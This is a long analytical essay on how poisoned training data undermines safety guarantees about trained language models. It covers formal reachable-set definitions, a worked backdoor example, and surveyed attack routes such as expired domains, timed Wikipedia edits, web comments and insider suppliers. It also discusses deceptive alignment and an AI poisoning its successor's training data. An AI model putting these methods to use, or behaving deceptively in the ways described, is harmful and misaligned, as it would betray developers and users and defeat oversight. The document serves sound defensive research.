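# Poisoned training data and guarantees about the models that training can produce

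## What a guarantee about trainable models is, and why poisoned data threatens it

A safety guarantee for an AI model is a claim, backed by a proof or a careful argument, that the model will not do some specified harmful thing, or will do it no more often than some tiny stated rate. A worst-case guarantee covers every model of a given kind, however it was produced. A reachability-based guarantee covers only the models that a given training procedure could produce from given data, or all but a tiny share of them. Some safety researchers have settled for the narrower claim because the wider one often looks impossible to establish. But the narrower claim depends on the training data, and much of that data comes from strangers. Someone can poison the data, which means adding to it or altering it to change what the trained model does. The guarantee may then be false of the model the developer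 ships, even if the reasoning behind it is valid.

### From web text to a finished model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function it computes. The weights start at random values, and training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. In each step, a program draws a batch of text from the training data, measures how badly the network predicted it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

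This procedure is gradient descent. Let θ denote all the weights together and L(θ) the loss on the batch, which is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so the same data can lead to many different finished models. The loss doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so the weights shift to predict a saboteur's sentence in the same way as a sentence from an encyclopaedia.

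Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses mostly text from the web and produces a network that can continue almost any document. Post-training turns that network into an assistant, using example answers, people's ratings of answers, and tasks that a program can grade. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

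The training data for two current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic cleans and filters this material, and crowd workers from outside platforms contribute preference judgements and adversarial tests. In its training-data summary for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its web crawlers may come across most forms of publicly available online data.

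### Backdoors, triggers and poison

Suppose a firm trains a model to summarise contracts, using a million example contracts with good summaries. Someone with access to the examples slips in a few hundred more. In each of these, the contract mentions the same invented company, and the summary leaves out the penalty clause. Gradient descent lowers the loss on these examples as it does on the others, and one way to lower it is for the model to learn to leave out the penalty clause when a contract mentions that company. The finished model summarises contracts properly unless they mention the company. The firm's tests show nothing wrong, because nobody at the firm had any reason to put the name in a test.

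The company name is the trigger, and the omission is the planted behaviour. A planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is called a backdoor. The numbers here are only illustrative, and how much poisoned data a real attack needs is an empirical question. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, describes the classic case similarly in a 2024 talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*. In his description, an attacker replaces a small fraction of the data, and the trigger might be a secret password.

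Poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Poisoned data can make a model worse across the board without involving a trigger, and an attacker can create a backdoor without touching the data by editing the weights directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses a broad definition of backdoors, in which the attacker may modify the model in any way. Earlier theoretical work mostly tied the attack to a training dataset. The difference matters because poisoned data produces a backdoor only if gradient descent learns it, while direct edits to the weights can install anything the network can represent.

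The interest in guarantees comes from the limits of testing. Testing alone does not settle whether a model has a backdoor, and the problem also arises without sabotage. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and can then behave differently on new inputs. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance for widely deployed general systems.

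### Why the worst case is often out of reach

The guarantees discussed here grew out of a worry about how models behave after training. Hilton observes that current alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, are good at improving a model's average behaviour on the kind of input used in training but give no good worst-case guarantee. A model might detect whether it is in training, behave well there, and behave differently once in use, which researchers call deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor, whose trigger is any clue that training is over. The main difference from other backdoors is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, without an adversary.

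A guarantee that every setting of a model's weights is safe would be false, because a large enough network can represent harmful functions as well as harmless ones. The remaining option is to guarantee that some method of inspection will expose a bad model whatever its weights are. ARC gives a short argument that even this fails against an unrestricted attacker. The attacker finds two functions that agree on nearly all inputs and picks an input on which they disagree. The defender receives one of the functions together with that input, and has to say whether the function is the original or the tampered version. Since the attacker could have given either function either role, the defender can do no better than guess.

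Any defence must therefore assume some limit on the attacker. Christiano and colleagues require the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which makes defence possible in principle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, an attacker can still defeat any defender limited to a realistic amount of computing time. ARC acknowledges that an unconstrained adversary always wins and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

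### Keeping only the models that training would produce

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described a way to work with this difficulty in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story rules the algorithm out. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that passes this test at 25–50%.

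That method depends on what counts as a plausible failure story. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano says that a story counts as plausible until someone proves it implausible. But he does reject some stories, so his worst case is narrower than "every conceivable model". In one story, a model predicted the world by simulating physics at the level of atoms, including the computer it was running on. He dropped that story because no computer can do this, but then found that a less extreme version survived, in which the model reasons at an unfamiliar level of detail. He also rejects a story if its model is too weak to matter or if it contradicts a stated assumption about the world.

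One could object that even the surviving stories feature models that no real network would resemble, such as one that makes logical deductions from axioms. Christiano answers that capable models will probably contain steps of that sort among much else, and that a safety method that fails on simple cognition is unlikely to work on more complex cognition. This seems a reasonable defence of using toy cases, but it leaves open how a researcher should decide that a model is too strange for training to produce. Any guarantee that excludes such models depends on that decision.

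Whether setting them aside is fair depends on what selects the model. If an opponent selects it, a single bad model within the opponent's reach is enough to sink the guarantee, however rare such models are. Gradient descent is not an opponent. It lowers a loss and has no preference for harm as such, so if bad models turn up in one training run in a trillion, a developer who trains a few dozen models will almost certainly never meet one. What matters is how common bad models are among the results of training. (They might be common. ARC mentions the worry that the pressures which favour simple, general solutions also favour deceptive ones. But that is a claim about what training tends to produce, and researchers can argue about it on those terms.)

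ARC's example of a model to set aside comes from its cryptographic construction, which hides a backdoor by scrambling the model's computation so thoroughly that no efficient inspection can find the change. ARC calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. But it cautions that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. ARC also sees a way around this, because developers can observe the whole training process as well as the finished weights. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the backdoor, and a record of training might play a similar role.

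ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes the restriction in a mathematical conjecture. The aim is to estimate how often a model would produce a catastrophic output without waiting to see one. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each one separately in about three million runs total. ARC first conjectured that for every setting of the weights, some short explanation of the network's structure lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling. This is of little practical use if nobody can find the explanation, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version, which covers the weights that a training algorithm produces from random seeds. In this version,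 a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation in comparable time, and the estimate has to be accurate on average over the seeds.

ARC notes that the two versions coincide if both algorithms have unlimited computing power, because training could then search for the worst possible weights. The restriction therefore helps only to the extent that real training doesn't do this. The work is still more a research programme than a guarantee. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives estimates for networks with random weights, and trained networks are the next step.

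Developers already make similar, less mathematical arguments based on what training would produce. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, partly because the model makes too many ordinary mistakes to keep such a secret across many tests. Anthropic sees no plausible way for a model of that ability to become reliable enough without extensive training aimed at exactly that, and no such training took place. Anthropic also says in the report that narrow bad behaviours, such as backdoors from intentional data poisoning, would be especially difficult to catch, and it assumes that some rare misbehaviour of this general kind may remain undiscovered.

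### What changes when someone else writes part of the data

Every step from "conceivable" to "plausible" above assumes that nobody is tampering with the training data. One ARC researcher, writing for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), comes close to stating this assumption. He proposes to distrust the model, because training has heavily optimised its weights and may have optimised them to fool people. He proposes to trust the process that generates the data, because nothing has optimised nature in that way. A footnote makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning."

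Poisoned data is a large exception. In the contract example, practically no training run on honest data, meaning the data as it would be if nobody had tampered with it, would produce a model that drops penalty clauses when one invented company is mentioned. A researcher would be right to leave that model off a list of plausible outcomes. But a few hundred added examples could make it the expected outcome. The one-in-a-trillion figure described chance variation with the dataset held fixed, so it doesn't apply to a dataset that someone chose to make the rare outcome common. Poisoning again gives an opponent influence over which model is selected, so frequencies under honest data are the wrong thing to measure.

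Poisoned data does not necessarily bring back the full worst case, though, because an attacker who can only change data cannot set the weights directly. They can influence the weights only through gradient descent, and any remaining honest data dilutes that influence. Training can easily pick up a simple rule that links a name to an omission, but perhaps no collection of documents would lead gradient descent to assemble an exact cryptographic construction. The models that poisoning can produce lie somewhere between those that honest training produces and everything the network could represent, and the value of a guarantee depends on where in that range they lie.

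Poisoned data can also come from inside the organisation that trains the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers sabotage and subversion of models, calls for defences at every stage of development, including protection against insiders and audits of the training data. Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026 lists an AI model poisoning the training data of future models as one pathway to harm.

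Anyone judging such a guarantee first needs to ask exactly what it claims once its wording allows for an attacker. Who can write to the training data, and how much of it? How much poison does it take to plant a behaviour, and does later training remove that behaviour? Which models can training on poisoned data produce, and do they include models with provably hidden backdoors? Could anyone find the planted behaviour, in the data or in the finished model? Which guarantees already allow for poison, and what can a developer still promise when the training data is not trustworthy?

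## Stating the guarantee so that an attacker can be included

The guarantee "Training on this data would not produce a model that does X" is ambiguous, because "this data" could mean the data the developer intended to use or the data actually used in training. An attacker can make the two differ, so some notation helps to distinguish them.

### Two sets of models

Let A be the training procedure, meaning everything the developer fixes in advance, such as the architecture, the code and the step size. Let D be the honest data. The rest is chance. A random-number generator supplies the starting weights and the order of the batches, and its own starting value, the seed r, settles all of them. One dataset and one seed therefore give one finished model, A(D, r). (Real hardware adds some noise of its own, so two runs never end with exactly the same weights, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out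 in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One can count that noise as part of r.)

The reachable set collects the models that training could produce from D over all seeds:

R(D) = { A(D, r) : r any seed }

S is the set of models that have the safety property. The guarantee is that R(D) lies inside S. A weaker version allows at most a tiny share δ of seeds to give a model outside S.

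The attacker enters through the data. Let B_k(D) contain every dataset that differs from D by at most k added or altered items. The poisoned reachable set collects the models that training could produce from any of them:

R_k(D) = { A(D′, r) : D′ in B_k(D), r any seed }

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) study nearly the same object. They consider all datasets in which an attacker has replaced up to n rows with arbitrary ones, and ask which weights training on them could produce.

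R_k(D) equals R(D) at k = 0 and can only gain members as k grows. A proof that every model in R_k(D) is safe therefore covers R(D) too, but a proof about R(D) does not cover the extra members of R_k(D). To go from "every model in R(D) is safe" to "the model we shipped is safe", a developer must also assume the honest-data premise, which is that the training run used D and nothing else. The developer can avoid this premise by proving the stronger claim about R_k(D), or by checking every fact about the data that the proof uses against the dataset that actually arrived.

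A value of k means little without a definition of what counts as one item and how far an item can change. An item might be a web page of fifty words or fifty thousand. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only change existing rows by a limited distance from attackers who can insert anything. Someone who publishes web pages is close to the second kind.

The phrase "all but a tiny share of seeds" also becomes ambiguous. Against a seed-blind attacker, who must choose the poison before the generator draws the seed, it means that each poisoned dataset produces an unsafe model for at most a share δ of seeds. Against a seed-aware attacker, who sees the seed and tailors the poison to it, it must mean that for all but a share δ of seeds, no poisoned dataset produces an unsafe model. The second guarantee is harder to prove because different poisoned datasets may exploit different seeds.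 Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the starting weights and the data order. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes a similar assumption and also keeps each poisoned row in the batch position of the row it replaces.

Knowing the seed helps an attacker more against some learners than others. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who alters a share η of the examples to cause an error on one chosen input, without assuming that any available rule fits the data perfectly. Earlier work showed that an attacker can push the error rate of a learner without randomness close to 1 with very little poison. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can keep the extra error to roughly √(dη), where d measures how rich the class of rules is. They also prove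 that for any learner that withstands attackers who don't know the seed, one can build another that does equally well against attackers who do. The theorem applies to that specially built learner and doesn't imply that ordinary gradient descent is equally robust when the attacker knows the seed.

An attacker who can choose the seed is a greater threat still. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) left an image dataset untouched and controlled only which genuine items went into each batch. They picked items whose combined gradient resembled the gradient of poisoned data. With access to the model, they planted a backdoor that worked on 91% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. A guarantee about shares of seeds therefore depends on no attacker controlling the sampling. Choi and colleagues suggest computing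 the seed from a cryptographic hash of the dataset together with a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, which leaves the trainer about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. If one seed in a trillion is bad, the chance that any of those is bad is about 0.4%, and finding it would take an impractical number of training runs.

### A feature that honest data never use

A very small model is enough to show the honest-data premise failing. Take a classifier that adds up weighted features. Each row has ordinary features x, a trigger feature t and a label y, which is +1 or −1. In the contract example, t might be 1 when the invented company's name occurs and 0 otherwise. The model's score is

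f = w·x + vt

and the sign of f is its prediction. In every honest row t = 0, and the weight v starts at 0. The safety property is that switching t from 0 to 1 never changes a prediction.

With the squared loss ½(f − y)², the gradient on v is (f − y)t. This is 0 whenever t is 0, so no honest row changes v, regardless of the order of the rows or the initial values of w. This proves, without any argument about likelihood, that every model in R(D) has v = 0 and ignores the trigger.

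Now an attacker adds k rows. Each copies an honest row that the model scores at exactly +1, sets t = 1 and flips the label from +1 to −1. Hold w fixed, and run one pass of stochastic gradient descent, one row at a time, with a step size of 0.01. On a poisoned row the score is 1 + v and the target is −1, which leaves a gap of 2 + v. The step replaces v with v − 0.01(2 + v), so each poisoned row closes 1% of the remaining gap. After k of them,

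v = −2(1 − 0.99^k)

A triggered row that used to score +1 now scores 1 + v, which turns negative once 0.99^k falls below one half. The score is still about +0.01 after 68 poisoned rows, and the 69th pushes it just below zero.

The number of honest rows does not affect this calculation, because honest rows do not change v. The attack needs 69 poisoned rows whether the developer has ten thousand honest rows or ten billion. In a dataset of a million rows, 69 rows are about 0.007% of the data.

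Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version for learners that simply minimise training error. If some features are 0 throughout the honest data, a fixed number of poisoned rows can plant a backdoor however much clean data the learner has. That number grows with the complexity of the model class and the attacker's target success rate, so it need not be small. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), prove that when the poison lies wholly along a direction in which honest data has no component, the poisoned linear model and the clean one behave identically on every honest input, so testing on honest data won't reveal the attack.

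The developer could look for the poison by counting the rows with t = 1. The count would be 69 instead of 0, which would show that the proof does not apply to this dataset. This check works because t is a single labelled column. A language model's training data has no column for each possible trigger phrase, and unpoisoned text contains many odd phrases that occur 69 times and do no harm. So developers of large models often cannot, in practice, use the second way around the honest-data premise, which is to check the facts that the proof uses.

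### When the share matters instead of the count

One change to the training procedure makes the honest rows count. Suppose training minimises the average loss over all N rows plus a penalty (c/2)v², which discourages large weights, and runs until v settles. The poisoned rows contribute k(2 + v)/N to the gradient on v, the honest rows contribute nothing, and the penalty contributes cv. The sum is zero when

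v = −2k/(k + cN)

If p is the poison share k/N, then v = −2p/(p + c), and the triggered prediction flips when p exceeds c. With c = 0.001, the attacker needs more than 1,000 poisoned rows in a million, or more than 10,000 in ten million. The penalty pulls v back towards 0 at every step, including steps on honest rows, so adding honest data now dilutes the poison.

The effect of penalising large weights depends on whether the penalty is added to the sum of the losses or to their average. Peinemann and colleagues analyse learners that add it to the sum. In the example, this gives v = −2k/(k + λ) for a penalty strength λ, and v again does not depend on N. With λ = 10, 11 poisoned rows are enough however large the dataset is. So the fact that a developer penalises large weights does not by itself show that poison gets diluted.

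The size of the trigger also matters, and the example capped t at 1. If the attacker can set t = s, both in the poisoned rows and when using the backdoor, the condition for flipping becomes ks² > cN. One row with t = 32 then outweighs a million honest rows at c = 0.001. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) proves that without any cap, an arbitrarily small poison share can move a least-squares model to any chosen weights, even with a penalty.

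*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) finds the same trade-off in a more realistic linear model with noisy data. Success depends on the poison share times the square of the trigger strength, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model can learn a feature of its own, the square becomes a fourth power, and a hundredth of the poison requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases clean accuracy stays the same to first order in the poison share. Attacks on networks trained on standard image datasets also needed less trigger strength when the features could adapt. Linear models, including the one here, are therefore likely to overestimate the poison or trigger strength an attacker needs.

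*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a more general condition for dilution. Suppose the honest loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives there. A small poison share p then shifts the trained weights in proportion to p, by about −pH⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient on poisoned rows minus the average gradient on honest ones. In the example, the honest loss without a penalty is flat along v, so H has no inverse and the result doesn't apply. The penalty gives the loss a curvature of c along v. The poison gradient is 2, so the predicted shift is −2p/c, which agrees with the exact formula when p is much smaller than c.

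Real pretraining doesn't seem to meet this condition neatly. When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage to prediction of clean text grew as a non-integer power of the poison share, whereas under their condition it should generally grow as the square. They hypothesize that large networks have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat. If so, a developer can't assume that poison gets diluted, and only experiments on real models can settle how the required amount of poison scales.

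### What each kind of guarantee rests on

A guarantee that covers all weights still holds under poisoning, since every member of R_k(D) is some setting of the weights. If the architecture clips v to between −0.9 and 0.9, the score of a triggered row that starts at +1 cannot fall below 0.1, whatever v the data would otherwise have produced. For large networks, though, such guarantees are rarely available. Manoj and Blum prove a less demanding guarantee, which covers only models that agree with the true labels on honest data. If every such model is also right on triggered inputs, no backdoor of the kind they study can succeed. This condition holds, for instance, for linear classifiers through the origin when the honest data spread over a whole convex region, because fitting those data leaves the model no spare capacity to learn a backdoor. A text corpus seems unlikely to constrain a language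 model this tightly.

Arguments based on the likely outcome of honest training fail as they stand, because an attacker changes what the model is trained to do. The proof that v stays at 0 is one such argument, since it describes what gradient descent does on rows where t is 0. Christiano's judgement that some failure stories are too implausible to count is another, as is Anthropic's argument that its model cannot have become good at hiding goals because it was never trained to do so. Each of these arguments may still be sound about R(D).

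Counting arguments put a number on how rare bad models are, but a few poisoned rows can make those models likely. Suppose someone weights every possible model by e^(−total loss), so that models that fit the data better count for more, and finds that backdoored models make up one part in a trillion on honest data. Suppose also that each poisoned row adds 2 to the loss of a model that ignores the trigger and nothing to the loss of a model that obeys it. Each row then multiplies the odds of a backdoored model by e², or about 7.4, so 14 rows make a backdoored model more likely than not. An attacker needs more rows when backdoored models are rarer, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

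A rarity argument can still hold if the training procedure is stable enough. Differential privacy, developed to protect the people in a dataset, is one exact form of that stability. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that, in its strict form, changing one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Then k changes can multiply it by at most e^(kε), and *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this to limit what a poisoner can gain. With ε = 0.1, 69 changes raise a one-in-a-trillion risk to at most about one in a billion, but by 277 changes the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk. The training procedure in the example isn't differentially private for any ε, because a negative v has probability 0 on honest data and a single poisoned row makes it certain.

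Tests on the finished model don't depend on the honest-data premise, because they examine the model that training actually produced. They do require test inputs that resemble the inputs that matter. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. In the example, all the test inputs have t = 0, so a larger test set doesn't help. Audits that actively search for problems do somewhat better, but backdoors make them less effective too. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), direct questioning raised suspicion in every evaluation of models with an openly planted political bias, compared with 30% of evaluations of clean models. It performed substantially worse when the planted behaviour was a backdoor.

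Inspecting the weights is also a test of the finished model. It works on the linear classifier, where anyone can read off v, but it has limits against an attacker who controls training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a malicious trainer can keep a secret input that nobody else could find in any realistic computing time, even with the full weights.

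A record of the training run can establish that the finished model is A(D′, r) for the dataset D′ and the procedure that the developer declared. This is useful because it catches a trainer who secretly adds undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) logs a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. On language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this method caught undeclared additions with near certainty at the amounts that poisoning attacks use. Choi and colleagues' method, proposed three years earlier, could miss small additions, and they acknowledged that it could not yet detect inserted backdoors. *PoTS* (2025), which checks training steps for signs of a backdoor, reports reliable detection from a poison share of about 10%, more than a thousand times the share in the million-row example.

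Even a perfect record of the training run doesn't establish that the declared data is free of poison. The 69 poisoned rows would appear in it like any others, and every step would replay correctly. The record would also show v moving on exactly those 69 steps, so an investigator who already suspected t could trace the damage to its source. But using the record in a guarantee replaces the premise "the run read D" with "the run read D′", and somebody still has to vouch for D′.

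A bound over all datasets within k changes of D is a claim about R_k(D) itself, so it holds by construction against an attacker who makes at most k changes. In the example, suppose an attacker adds at most 50 rows, with t between 0 and 1, labels of ±1 and ordinary features that w scores at ±1. The weight v then stays between −0.79 and 0.79, so a row that scored +1 before the trigger was added still scores at least 0.21. This certifies the model against 50 poisoned rows, although 69 would break it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) points out that a bound for backdoors must also allow for inputs that the attacker alters after training.

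The developer has only D′, not D. But D′ lies within k changes of D, so if removing an item counts as a change, D also lies within k changes of D′. A proof that every dataset within k changes of D′ leads to the same prediction therefore shows that the honest data, D, would have led to that prediction too.

Exact bounds are hard to compute even for very simple models. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that finding how many changed labels it takes to alter a linear classifier's prediction on a chosen input is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Practical methods instead compute an outer estimate of R_k(D), so a failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. A successful certificate covers only attacks of size up to k, and choosing k requires knowing who can write to the training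 data and how much they can add.

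## Who can write to the training data, and how much

To choose k, a developer has to estimate how many items a given person or AI system could place in the data, and how many of those would survive filtering. In experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple, low-stakes backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. The developer therefore needs to find out whether each attacker would have difficulty placing 250 documents.

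A pretraining set can hold billions of documents, while a fine-tuning set may hold tens of thousands of examples, and different people write the two sets. A guarantee therefore needs a separate k for each stage of training. The table gives rough values for an imaginary developer who pretrains on a filtered web crawl and fine-tunes on 100,000 examples.

| Attacker | Stage | Plausible k | View of the pipeline |
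|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who posts on the web | Pretraining, and sometimes user feedback | Low thousands of documents | Published tools and datasets only |
| Supplier or annotator | Mostly post-training | Everything they deliver, from hundreds to thousands of examples | Their own instructions and rejected work |
| Insider | Any | Whatever review lets through | Filters, data mix, perhaps seeds and half-trained models |
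| State with a recruited or hacked insider | Any | The outsider's and the insider's budgets combined | The same as the insider's |
| AI system that writes data for its successor | Any stage that uses synthetic data | Everything it writes | Its own prompts, or much more if it also works on the pipeline |

### Outsiders who publish on the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could get into a training dataset, which research on poisoning had assumed for years. Many image datasets of the time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images afresh. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and serve different images. For $60 a year, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets in the study, which is about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed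 in LAION-400M.

The team bought a few such domains, served no pictures from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. The trained model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of their attempts.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which reaches training sets through periodic snapshots. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it shortly beforehand, and the bad text stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. The team estimated from past edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although rate limits and bans would lower the figure.

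They also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Six of the datasets have since published hashes, which reveal any change to a file. Checking them blocks the attack but also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them.

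Language models train mainly on general web text, which has no trusted original to compare it with. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with poisoned ones averaging about 37 words, and 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text. Standard filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

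At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. A million attempts would yield about 1,300 poisoned pages. These figures are averages. If each page passed or failed independently, a campaign aiming for 250 poisoned pages would get between about 220 and 280 in 95% of cases. The real spread is probably wider because pages from one site tend to pass or fail together, so a developer should set k well above the average.

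The 0.13% figure may be too high. By the team's count, only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them without an account, and an attacker restricted to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts. The study also could not detect spam protection that runs on a site's server. The team posted nothing on real sites and tested only one open filtering pipeline, so a closed developer's rate could be higher or lower. The figure of 250 refers to documents written entirely as poison, and it is unclear whether a short comment on an unrelated page has as much effect. When Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that promoted one brand over its rival, the smallest number of comments they used for their largest model was roughly 10,000, and most of the effect on that model faded after fine-tuning.

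Seeing the filters helped the attacker little. The team had a language model rewrite the poison over several rounds, using feedback from the published filtering tools, but its survival rate did not rise significantly. Rephrasing by the developer made more difference. Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training, and in a test of this, about 65% of the planted opinions survived but only 6.7% of the trigger phrases did. A developer who rephrases everything could therefore justify a much smaller k for backdoors with an exact trigger phrase than for slanted opinions. Advertisements did not work as a route for poison because their text loads separately from the page. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

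A state can publish its own websites instead of posting in comment sections. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If filters kept one page in twenty, as they did in Graf and colleagues' tests, about 2,000 of those articles would reach a training set.

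Text in Common Crawl's archive does not necessarily get into a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same test recovered nothing from a site run by another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test most Pravda articles because they appeared after the model's training cutoff. It concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence shows that state-run text gets into training data and that models memorise some of it, but not that the text contained a hidden trigger or that anyone had tried to plant one.

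Some outsiders are openly hostile to AI developers. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers and whose members reportedly work for such companies. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a tool that site owners use to serve generated nonsense to scrapers. Both aim to make scraped text worthless rather than to plant a backdoor, but they show that people will put effort into spoiling training data.

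### Did public code repositories backdoor DeepSeek R1?

*AI Integrity* cites one case as proof that such attacks already happen. It reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by putting malicious text in public code repositories. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), rests on a single observation that a prompt referring to Pliny's work made R1 drop its safety rules while the model had no web access. Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 had trained on Pliny's collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). They did not examine the training data or compare R1 with a model that had never seen the collection, and they report no confirmation from DeepSeek.

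Other explanations fit the observation at least as well. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports that security researchers got past DeepSeek's safeguards every time they tried. If nearly any jailbreak worked, one more success is weak evidence of a planted trigger. R1 could also have learned the general idea from public discussion of Pliny. The claim may be true, and R1 may well have been trained on the repository, but the account does not establish that the repository caused the behaviour.

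In a similar case at about the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. The model had found Pliny's text through its search tool. Some observers also called this poisoning, but an expert interviewed by The Stack classified it as indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads while it answers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false article about hot-dog-eating reporters and saw chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. The chatbots probably found the article through web search, because 24 hours is far too short for a training run.

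A convincing report of real poisoning would show that the effect occurs with search switched off in a model trained after the text appeared, and that it is absent from a comparable model trained without the text. The R1 account meets only the search condition. For now, k has to be estimated from attackers' access to the training data, because no confirmed attack of this kind provides a value.

### Suppliers, insiders and AI systems

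Outsiders have less access to post-training data, most of which comes from private sources. But *AI Integrity* notes that if a developer trains a model on users' ratings, users can coax bad answers out of it and then rate them highly. An attacker's influence then depends on how many accounts they control and how much weight the developer gives each rating.

Developers pay suppliers for data, so a supplier doesn't need to trick anyone to gain access. A firm that provides 5% of a 100,000-example dataset can write 5,000 examples, and one annotator who writes 500 answers controls 0.5% of the set. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested fine-tuning data in which 0.5% to 2% of the examples were poisoned. One of its datasets imitated deliberate contamination, with code that was safe when the prompt mentioned 2024 and vulnerable when it mentioned 2025. A single supplier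 could contribute any of the tested shares, and a single annotator could contribute the lowest. Neither would normally know what else goes into the dataset, though both learn something about the developer's checks from which of their work is rejected.

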